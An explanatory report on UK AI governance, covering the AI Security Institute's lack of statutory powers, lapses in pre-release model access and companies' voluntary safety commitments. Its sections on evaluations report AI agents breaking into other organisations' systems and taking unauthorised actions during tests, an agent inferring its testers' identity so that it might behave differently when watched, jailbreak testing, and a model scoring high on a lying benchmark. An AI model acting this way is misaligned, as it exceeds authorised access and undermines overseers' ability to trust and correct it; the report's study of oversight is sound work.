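# Enforceable AI governance in the UK, and whether its AI Security Institute can set binding standards

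## What does the UK have instead of an AI law?

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence. Its ministers rely on existing regulators in particular fields, such as medicine or finance, and on a government institute that tests the most capable AI models with their makers' consent. Much of the rest depends on companies' public promises. When a member of the House of Lords asked for an AI bill in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that AI is "already regulated in the UK", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). Her questioner called the policy "wait and see". Both descriptions are partly right. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has to obey medical and data protection law, as it would with any other tool, but Parliament has passed no statute specifically for companies that train and sell very powerful models.

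Many arguments about AI rules in the UK depend on the difference between developers, which build models, and deployers, which put them to use. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs ChatGPT on them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so any law about it has to cover a changing set of models.

The AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the institute") is a team inside government, founded in November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute is not a regulator, and it tests models that developers provide voluntarily.

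### Five principles without a legal duty

The present approach dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, which is a formal statement of policy that usually comes before any legislation. In that paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers set out five principles for AI in every sector:

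- safety, which takes in security and robustness as well
- transparency about AI systems, and an ability to explain them, as far as the setting calls for it
- fairness
- accountability, with governance to support it
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision or outcome and get a remedy

Ministers chose not to give the principles a basis in an Act of Parliament. They left existing regulators to interpret the principles, each within its own field, and ruled out a new AI regulator. They reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot poses different risks when it gives medical advice than when it summarises a long article, and a medical regulator is better placed to judge the advice than a general AI regulator would be. They also thought that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the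 technology.

The white paper included one proposal for legislation. Ministers expected to make regulators "have due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary. Such a duty obliges regulators to consider principles such as fairness or transparency when they make decisions, but places no obligations on companies. Ministers postponed it a year later in their response to the white paper's public consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). They preferred to keep the arrangement adaptable for the time being, and asked fourteen public bodies to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024.

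The main dates since the white paper are these:

- November 2023: Sunak hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agree a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. He launches the AI Safety Institute as the summit closes, on 2 November, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.
- February 2024: In their response to the consultation, ministers make a case for binding requirements on frontier developers at some future date.
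- July 2024: The new Labour government says in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws it plans for the session, that it will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. The wording is in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024).
- February 2025: The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renames the body the AI Security Institute.
- May 2026: Another King's Speech passes without an AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reported.
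- Summer 2026: OpenAI and then Anthropic disclose that their models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) links the incidents to a backbench bill that would prohibit artificial superintelligence.
- 30 November 2026: The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warns a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control.

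### The case for binding rules

The February 2024 response, written by defenders of sector-by-sector regulation, explains why that approach might not be enough for general-purpose models. Each regulator covers only its own field, but one model can underlie both a recruitment tool and a hospital system, so a single flaw can do harm in both. No regulator is responsible for the model itself. Existing rules mostly apply to the deployer, who may be unable to find the flaw.

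The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology illustrated this with a hypothetical accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built the tool on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates, and a rejected candidate brings a claim. Under equality law, it can be difficult to hold anyone but the accountancy firm liable, even though the bias came from the data used to train the foreign company's model.

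Ministers also accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary promises would become much harder to govern if more firms reached the frontier. So they sketched a possible law that would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The government would identify those models by the computing power used in training and by tests of capability in risky areas. Their developers might then have duties on risk management, corporate governance or openness about training data.

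But they also set conditions for considering legislation. Existing safeguards would have to be no longer adequate, and they would need to have found a targeted remedy. They would have to lack confidence that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also need to be confident that a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

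That list is demanding, and its last item alone would let a government that wants to wait do so almost indefinitely, because nobody can prove in advance how a law will affect innovation. Still, the argument for waiting had some force in early 2024. The institute was three months old, and Parliament would have had to write thresholds and tests into law before anyone in government had much experience of using them.

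### The bill that did not come

Labour entered office in July 2024 with a stronger promise: its manifesto had offered binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. According to Edwards and Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, Kyle had proposed a statutory code earlier that year that would require companies to share their test data. The King's Speech was already a retreat from this. It announced more than 35 bills but no specific AI law, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), and the government promised only to "seek to establish" legislation.

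The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 then pushed regulators away from enforcement and towards promoting AI in their sectors, according to RPC's *Part 1*, a law firm's guide. An opinion column, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), complained in March 2026 that neither a draft bill expected by the end of 2024 nor a consultation trailed for late 2025 had appeared. Backbenchers proposed bills of their own. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced one for a standalone AI regulator in November 2023, but IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024) warned that such bills rarely become law. A bill with the same title returned to the Lords in March 2025 and got no further than its first reading.

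Kyle renamed the institute in the same period and narrowed its remit. At its launch in 2023, the remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists were not there to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He said they would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or mount cyber-attacks, and how it might undermine human control. The institute therefore no longer looks into fairness, although fairness is one of the five principles.

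When asked in the Lords about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to the institute and to a forthcoming Regulating for Growth Bill, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That bill is mainly about helping firms try out new products. A law firm writing on Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027, but ministers can introduce a bill without waiting for one.

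Burnham used his statement of 30 November to propose four "guardrails" rather than an AI law. He was responding to a letter from the institute, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will work on substantially more capable systems. He wants the G20 countries to adopt the guardrails in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

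The language for the companies was softer. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the official account of the statement, the Prime Minister "has asked" them to be transparent and responsible, and is offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The account mentions new money for testing and defence, and a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is chiefly about protecting essential services from attack, but it does not mention an AI bill. The international half of the plan is also difficult because Donald Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails, as the Associated Press pointed out in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

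### What "enforceable" means

A company's public promise to behave safely is a voluntary commitment, which no court or regulator can enforce as such. A statutory duty is an obligation imposed by an Act of Parliament or by regulations that ministers make under one. People use words such as "standard", "framework" and "guardrail" for both, which makes it hard to tell what an announcement would change. Here, a binding standard means a requirement with legal consequences for those who fail to meet it.

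For a rule to be enforceable, four things have to be in place:

1. a duty on a named party
2. a standard against which to measure that party's conduct
3. a body that can obtain the evidence, whether or not the party wants to give it
4. a consequence for failure

Medical devices show the four working together. The manufacturer owes the duty, and safety requirements supply the standard. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces them, and can have an unsafe device taken off the market or, in serious cases, have the manufacturer prosecuted. If any one of the four is missing, the others lose most of their use, because an inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and the threat of a fine isn't credible if nobody can find out what happened.

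Frontier developers have promised, in one form or another, to test their systems before release, a practice usually called pre-deployment testing. According to the government, leading companies pledged at Bletchley to give the institute "priority access" to their systems, and agreed with governments that testing should happen both before and after release.

Each company makes the promise for itself, but has no legal duty to keep it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* covered the story when the Liberal Democrat leader raised it in the Commons. The week before, OpenAI had let the institute test its own new model, GPT-6 Astra. Both companies were within their legal rights. If the report is right, it also bears on the condition ministers set in 2024, because "all relevant parties" plainly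 includes Anthropic.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke the promise, because "priority access" has no defined standard. The term does not specify which models a company must submit, how long before release it must submit them, or whether testers may switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. A developer that allows three days and one that allows two months can both claim to have kept the promise. There is also no pass mark, and the government wrote in 2024 that the institute would not certify any system as "safe" because it was not clear that the available techniques could justify such a verdict. Parliament could still legally require developers to submit to a test well before anyone can define what it means to pass, but somebody would have to write down what the test involves.

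The UK is closest to having the body it would need, because the AI Security Institute already has the staff and experience to judge a model. But the institute has no power to demand a model or the records of a company's own tests, so it sees only what developers choose to show it.

The law imposes no consequence on a company that skips the test. The company may lose some goodwill and some customers, which can matter to a firm that sells itself on safety. In September the result was a newspaper story and an awkward question at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham replied that AI poses risks to national security and could also help keep the country safe, and the Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

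## What can the AI Security Institute do today?

The AI Security Institute can ask a developer for a model, test it, and tell the developer and ministers what it found. It has no legal powers, because ministers set it up without going to Parliament. That also let it start work quickly in 2023.

### A team that ministers created and can move

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small body that spent four months building a team to evaluate the risks of new models. Rishi Sunak's government turned it into the institute in November 2023 and announced the change in a press release. No Act of Parliament created the institute or set out its functions. Legally, it is part of a government department, like any other team of civil servants. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it with advisory bodies.

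Later ministers have changed the institute just as informally. Peter Kyle renamed it in a speech. Ten days later, he wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and that he had set up a team inside it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office (Kyle, 2025). A minister could not redirect a regulator such as Ofcom so easily, because Parliament has written Ofcom's duties into law.

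Soon after he became Prime Minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the whole institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July. On 30 November, the institute's website posted the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, on a page whose footer still placed the institute in the old department. But Cabinet Office spokespeople now answer press questions about the institute, as one did for IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

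The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works across two departments. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, calls the break-up a mistake, partly because the minister used to have one united department behind him. Burnham did not need Parliament's permission to transfer the institute, and a later Prime Minister would not need permission to shrink or close it.

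Parliament can still question the institute, though it may have to wait for answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to Henry de Zoete on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and gone almost two months without a confirmation. The institute had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

The institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report on WSOC-TV, the American body is allocated about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's budget, which implies about $80 million for the institute. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, called the institute the best-funded government agency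 that focuses on regularly evaluating powerful models.

Staff are harder for the institute to get than money, because AI companies want the same people. It had hired more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, six months after its launch, and was opening an office in San Francisco to recruit more, according to techUK's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical talent to government despite paying less than the private sector.

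### How an evaluation works

The institute evaluates models with the developer's consent, and had tested more than 30 on that basis by October 2025, according to Westminster Brief. A developer can refuse, and the public may never find out, because outsiders cannot easily tell who has agreed to what. An MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. In January 2026 Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, Westminster Brief reports.

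The institute gets access to a model if the developer agrees, sometimes when very few others can use it. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute was still able to test Mythos 5 after Anthropic restricted it to selected American organisations following a US government review.

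The testers then measure what the model can do. In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models. Some of the tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others simulated a whole attack, in which the model must carry out a long series of steps in the right order. The institute reported continued improvement on the exercises and a significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

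One simulation is a 32-step attack on a network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the low end would be worrying, because an attacker can often try again. Models have also improved quickly. In December 2025 the institute reported that they succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years before, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

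Another group of testers attacks the model's safeguards. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safety rules across a wide range of forbidden subjects. The institute also checks whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, misbehave without being told to. In August its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the lab, according to The Next Web.

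Agents can also learn about the people testing them. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off environment and tried to hide from it where it was running. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can tell a government laboratory is testing it may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, which makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

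The institute then tells the developer what it found. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the purpose was to work with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the old department's annual report, say pre-deployment evaluations have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

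The jailbreak tests offer some evidence on whether the repairs work. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but several model generations later they needed hours. Such an increase would be expected if developers were closing the holes that testers found. But developers also research safeguards themselves, and the figures do not separate the effect of that research from the effect of the institute's reports. The institute still got past the protections of every system it tested, and several hours of skilled work will not put off a determined attacker.

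In a separate government project, two pilots used frontier AI to search the government's own computer systems, and officials found and fixed more than a thousand potential weaknesses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government could order these repairs because it owned the systems, but only the developer can repair a weakness that the institute finds in Claude or GPT.

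The developer also decides whether to release the model. In October Narayan told companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no power to stop them. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, WSOC-TV reported. The company also chose how long the delay would be.

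Finally, the institute aims to publish its results where commercial and security concerns allow. It published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests. Computer Weekly noted that the institute was careful not to present that report as policy recommendations. Publishing a result can embarrass a company or warn its customers, but the company can still sell the model.

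### How early access lapsed in September 2026

The institute lost pre-release access to major US models in September 2026. In October, IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received such models before their release.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute when it released the model to approved partners on 1 September. It was the first major model the institute had missed, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Next Web. Comparable American organisations did receive it. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The institute had still tested OpenAI's Astra, so at that point the decision could have been limited to one company and one model.

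On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

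Reports differ on whether the White House was also behind the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to the American request. Bloomberg reported only that Anthropic had withheld the model and had not told the institute why. The official's remark about a standing policy fits LBC's version, but the testing of Astra is harder to reconcile with it, because Astra was also a new American frontier model. Either the White House treated the two companies differently, or it cleared Astra in time, or Anthropic made its own choice.

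The reversal came on 11 October. The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced it the next day and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

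Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The Cabinet Office says the institute's scientists were evaluating "the latest generation" of models by 12 October. If that generation includes the models launched on 22 September, customers had already been using them for almost three weeks.

If a developer refuses access before release, the institute can sometimes test the model afterwards as an ordinary customer. It would then face the same safeguards as other customers, and it would learn of a danger only once the public was exposed to it. Customers can also lose access. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules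 for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

Critics of the arrangement disagree about what to conclude from the events of September. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, instead called for governments to make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that the institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. That gives developers a practical reason to keep using it and may help explain why access came back, but another request from the White House could outweigh that reason. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology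 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

### Why ministers cannot simply order a test

Giving the institute a power to demand models would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. So would letting it do any of the following:

- delay or block a release
- order a developer to repair a weakness or withdraw a model
- fine anyone

The reason goes back to the Case of Proclamations of 1610. James I had used proclamations to ban new buildings in and around London and to stop people making starch from wheat. His council asked Sir Edward Coke, one of the country's most senior judges, whether the king could lawfully do this. Coke consulted other judges, and they answered that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation, because that would change the law, which he could not do without Parliament. They added that the king had only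 the powers that the law of the land allowed him.

Ministers now exercise most of the Crown's powers, so the same limit applies to them. They may set up a team of scientists, pay it with money that Parliament has voted, and ask a company for its model, as anyone may. But if the Cabinet Office ordered Anthropic to hand over a model, the company could refuse, and a court would side with it unless an Act gave ministers that power. A contract with the government can also bind a developer, but only if the developer agrees to the terms.

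National security doesn't give ministers a general power to act without legislation. Some of the Crown's old powers survive, mainly in defence and foreign affairs, but judges will not add to them. In a 1960s case about the BBC's taxes, Lord Justice Diplock said it was "350 years and a civil war too late" for the courts to broaden them. A Prime Minister alarmed by a new model could ask the company to delay its release, but would need Parliament to pass a law to compel it.

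### The letter to the Prime Minister and the G20 standards

Although the institute cannot give orders to companies, it can get a Prime Minister's attention. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he cited their letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to The Straits Times, the directors warned that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought "recursive" self-improvement much closer in recent months. In recursive self-improvement, AI improves itself without human involvement. The directors said they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

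A Prime Minister can reasonably act on such an uncertain warning, and Burnham did. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But the letter was advice to the government and did not change developers' legal duties.

The AI Security Institute's next project is a set of technical standards. In September, Burnham told the UN that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argued that AI's progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while a model was still in development. A test just before release comes too late for these risks. In July, for example, OpenAI's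 agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, before OpenAI had released the AI involved to any customers.

In the same post, the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to help companies agree on best practice, which might later contribute to formal standards. After Burnham's November statement, IBTimes UK reported that the institute was expected to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so that governments could discuss them. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there in December. According to Politico's analysis, as relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham would probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

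Publishing the standards would not bind anyone. One standard might require developers to keep agents off the open internet during dangerous tests and to report any escape within a day. A developer that ignored it would not break British law, because Parliament has not required anyone to follow the institute's standards. The institute would also have no right to inspect the company's records to see whether an agent had escaped. If the G20's leaders endorsed the standard as part of Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, a developer would find it more embarrassing to refuse, but a G20 declaration isn't law. Even a treaty would not bind companies in Britain unless Parliament passed legislation to put it into domestic law.

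The institute could still usefully publish a standard for what the "priority access" promised at Bletchley must include. Outsiders could then at least tell whether a developer had given that access, provided the developer or the institute disclosed the facts.

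## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their safety commitments and broken a few outright. More often, they have rewritten a commitment or worded it so loosely that nobody can tell whether they kept it.

The threat of a fine can deter a company from breaking a clear promise, but a company that edits its own policy before the promise falls due hasn't broken it. To prevent that, Parliament would have to put the requirement somewhere the company can't edit it. A vague promise would still be vague in an Act, so someone would have to define it first.

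### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Joe Biden's White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They said they would:

- test models for dangerous capabilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
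- protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and use to run the model
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety
- research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. But the July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered only those more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

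Developers were slow to keep the promise of pre-release testing they made at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the AI Security Institute the access they had agreed to.

The next summit, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that sixteen companies signed them in Seoul in May 2024 and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy setting out which risks it measures and what it will do when they reach certain levels. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, each also had to define when a risk becomes "intolerable", and promised not to develop or deploy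 a model beyond that point. Because the companies chose their own thresholds, they could also change them.

According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the Seoul signatories also promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and their risk assessments, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped with testing. They did not specify within how many days a company had to publish.

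### How researchers have scored the companies

The fullest check on the American commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

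The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower one fits the other numbers, because the five companies that scored met at most two of the three indicators, which limits the average to 21%. On sharing information with governments, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, because each had an agreement that let the American AI Safety Institute test its models.

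A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so the scores do not show that companies broke 47% of their promises. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any evidence, and a company that protects its model weights well has a good reason not to describe how. Other scores are too high. Companies that make no audio or image models met most of the indicators on labelling audio and images without doing anything. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

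Two of the researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 judgements, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. One commitment asks companies to "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and almost any company could point to something it had done to meet that.

The frameworks that companies published after Seoul are longer, but many have the same problem. The non-profit SaferAI scored 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI gave lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider" than for "we will", because "may" does not commit a company to act.

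SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But the companies could do much better without developing new methods. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. SaferAI did not assess the quality of the tests that companies promised. It scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

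SaferAI also found some clearly broken promises, which are easy to judge because they only require checking whether a document exists. Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model.

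Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had still not published their frameworks by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, recommended that both do so. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F.

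The Future of Life Institute followed its *AI Safety Index* (2025) with a new edition in which no company did well. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The leaders' scores had hardly changed since the previous edition. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points, on a scale where an A is worth 4, but that lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. Among the lower-scoring companies, Meta improved from 1.10 to 1.32, and xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

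The index is better evidence about general safety practice than about whether companies kept their promises. Only one of its 37 headings is about adherence to the Seoul commitments. Another is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which no company promised to do at Seoul. The experts chose their own weightings and had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey meant to fill the gaps. The index also uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its marks on frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The index's evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company a few weeks later.

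### Google and the late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, according to TIME, and said it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card with the release. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered when asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

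In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay a "failure to honour" what Google had promised at Seoul. They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail on outside testing, and that Google had refused to confirm whether the AI Security Institute had taken part. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

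Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception", Nolan reports. The company thus confirmed that the institute had tested the model, but did not say when. Critics say it has since confirmed that it gave the institute no access before the release. If so, Google also fell short of what it had agreed at Bletchley.

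PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, sets out its case in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. It is persuasive about the purpose of the promise, because a safety report is most useful before large numbers of people start using a model. But the wording gives Google more room, because the Seoul text has no deadline. Google also called its March release a "preview" and said a fuller report would follow when the final version was ready. A court asked to enforce the text would first have to decide when a preview becomes a release.

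The parliamentarians' own demands would have removed most of that doubt. They asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say when they did so

Anyone with a calendar could then check whether Google had kept its word.

Other companies have used similar gaps. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". In 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit in xAI's own framework by scoring 71.9% on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that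 carry out tasks on their own.

### How Anthropic removed its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for years the best-known promise of this kind. The company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the old policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

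On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy without that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the new policy, Anthropic promised a published roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and more outside review.

Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. It said that if one company stopped, the others would carry on, and the most careful developer would lose its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic had also warned in the old policy that it might revise its key commitments if rivals were not making similar ones. So changing the policy did not break it, and the company made the change openly.

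But a promise to pause is only worth something when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the most obvious reason is that it would fall behind a competitor. Anthropic removed the promise for that situation. The academic paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how one company weakening its standards can give its rivals a commercial reason to follow. The paper rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of its six measures of good governance and "strained" on the other two.

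By June 2026, the other leading companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable. A company can hardly keep that promise if it is unwilling to stop while its competitors continue.

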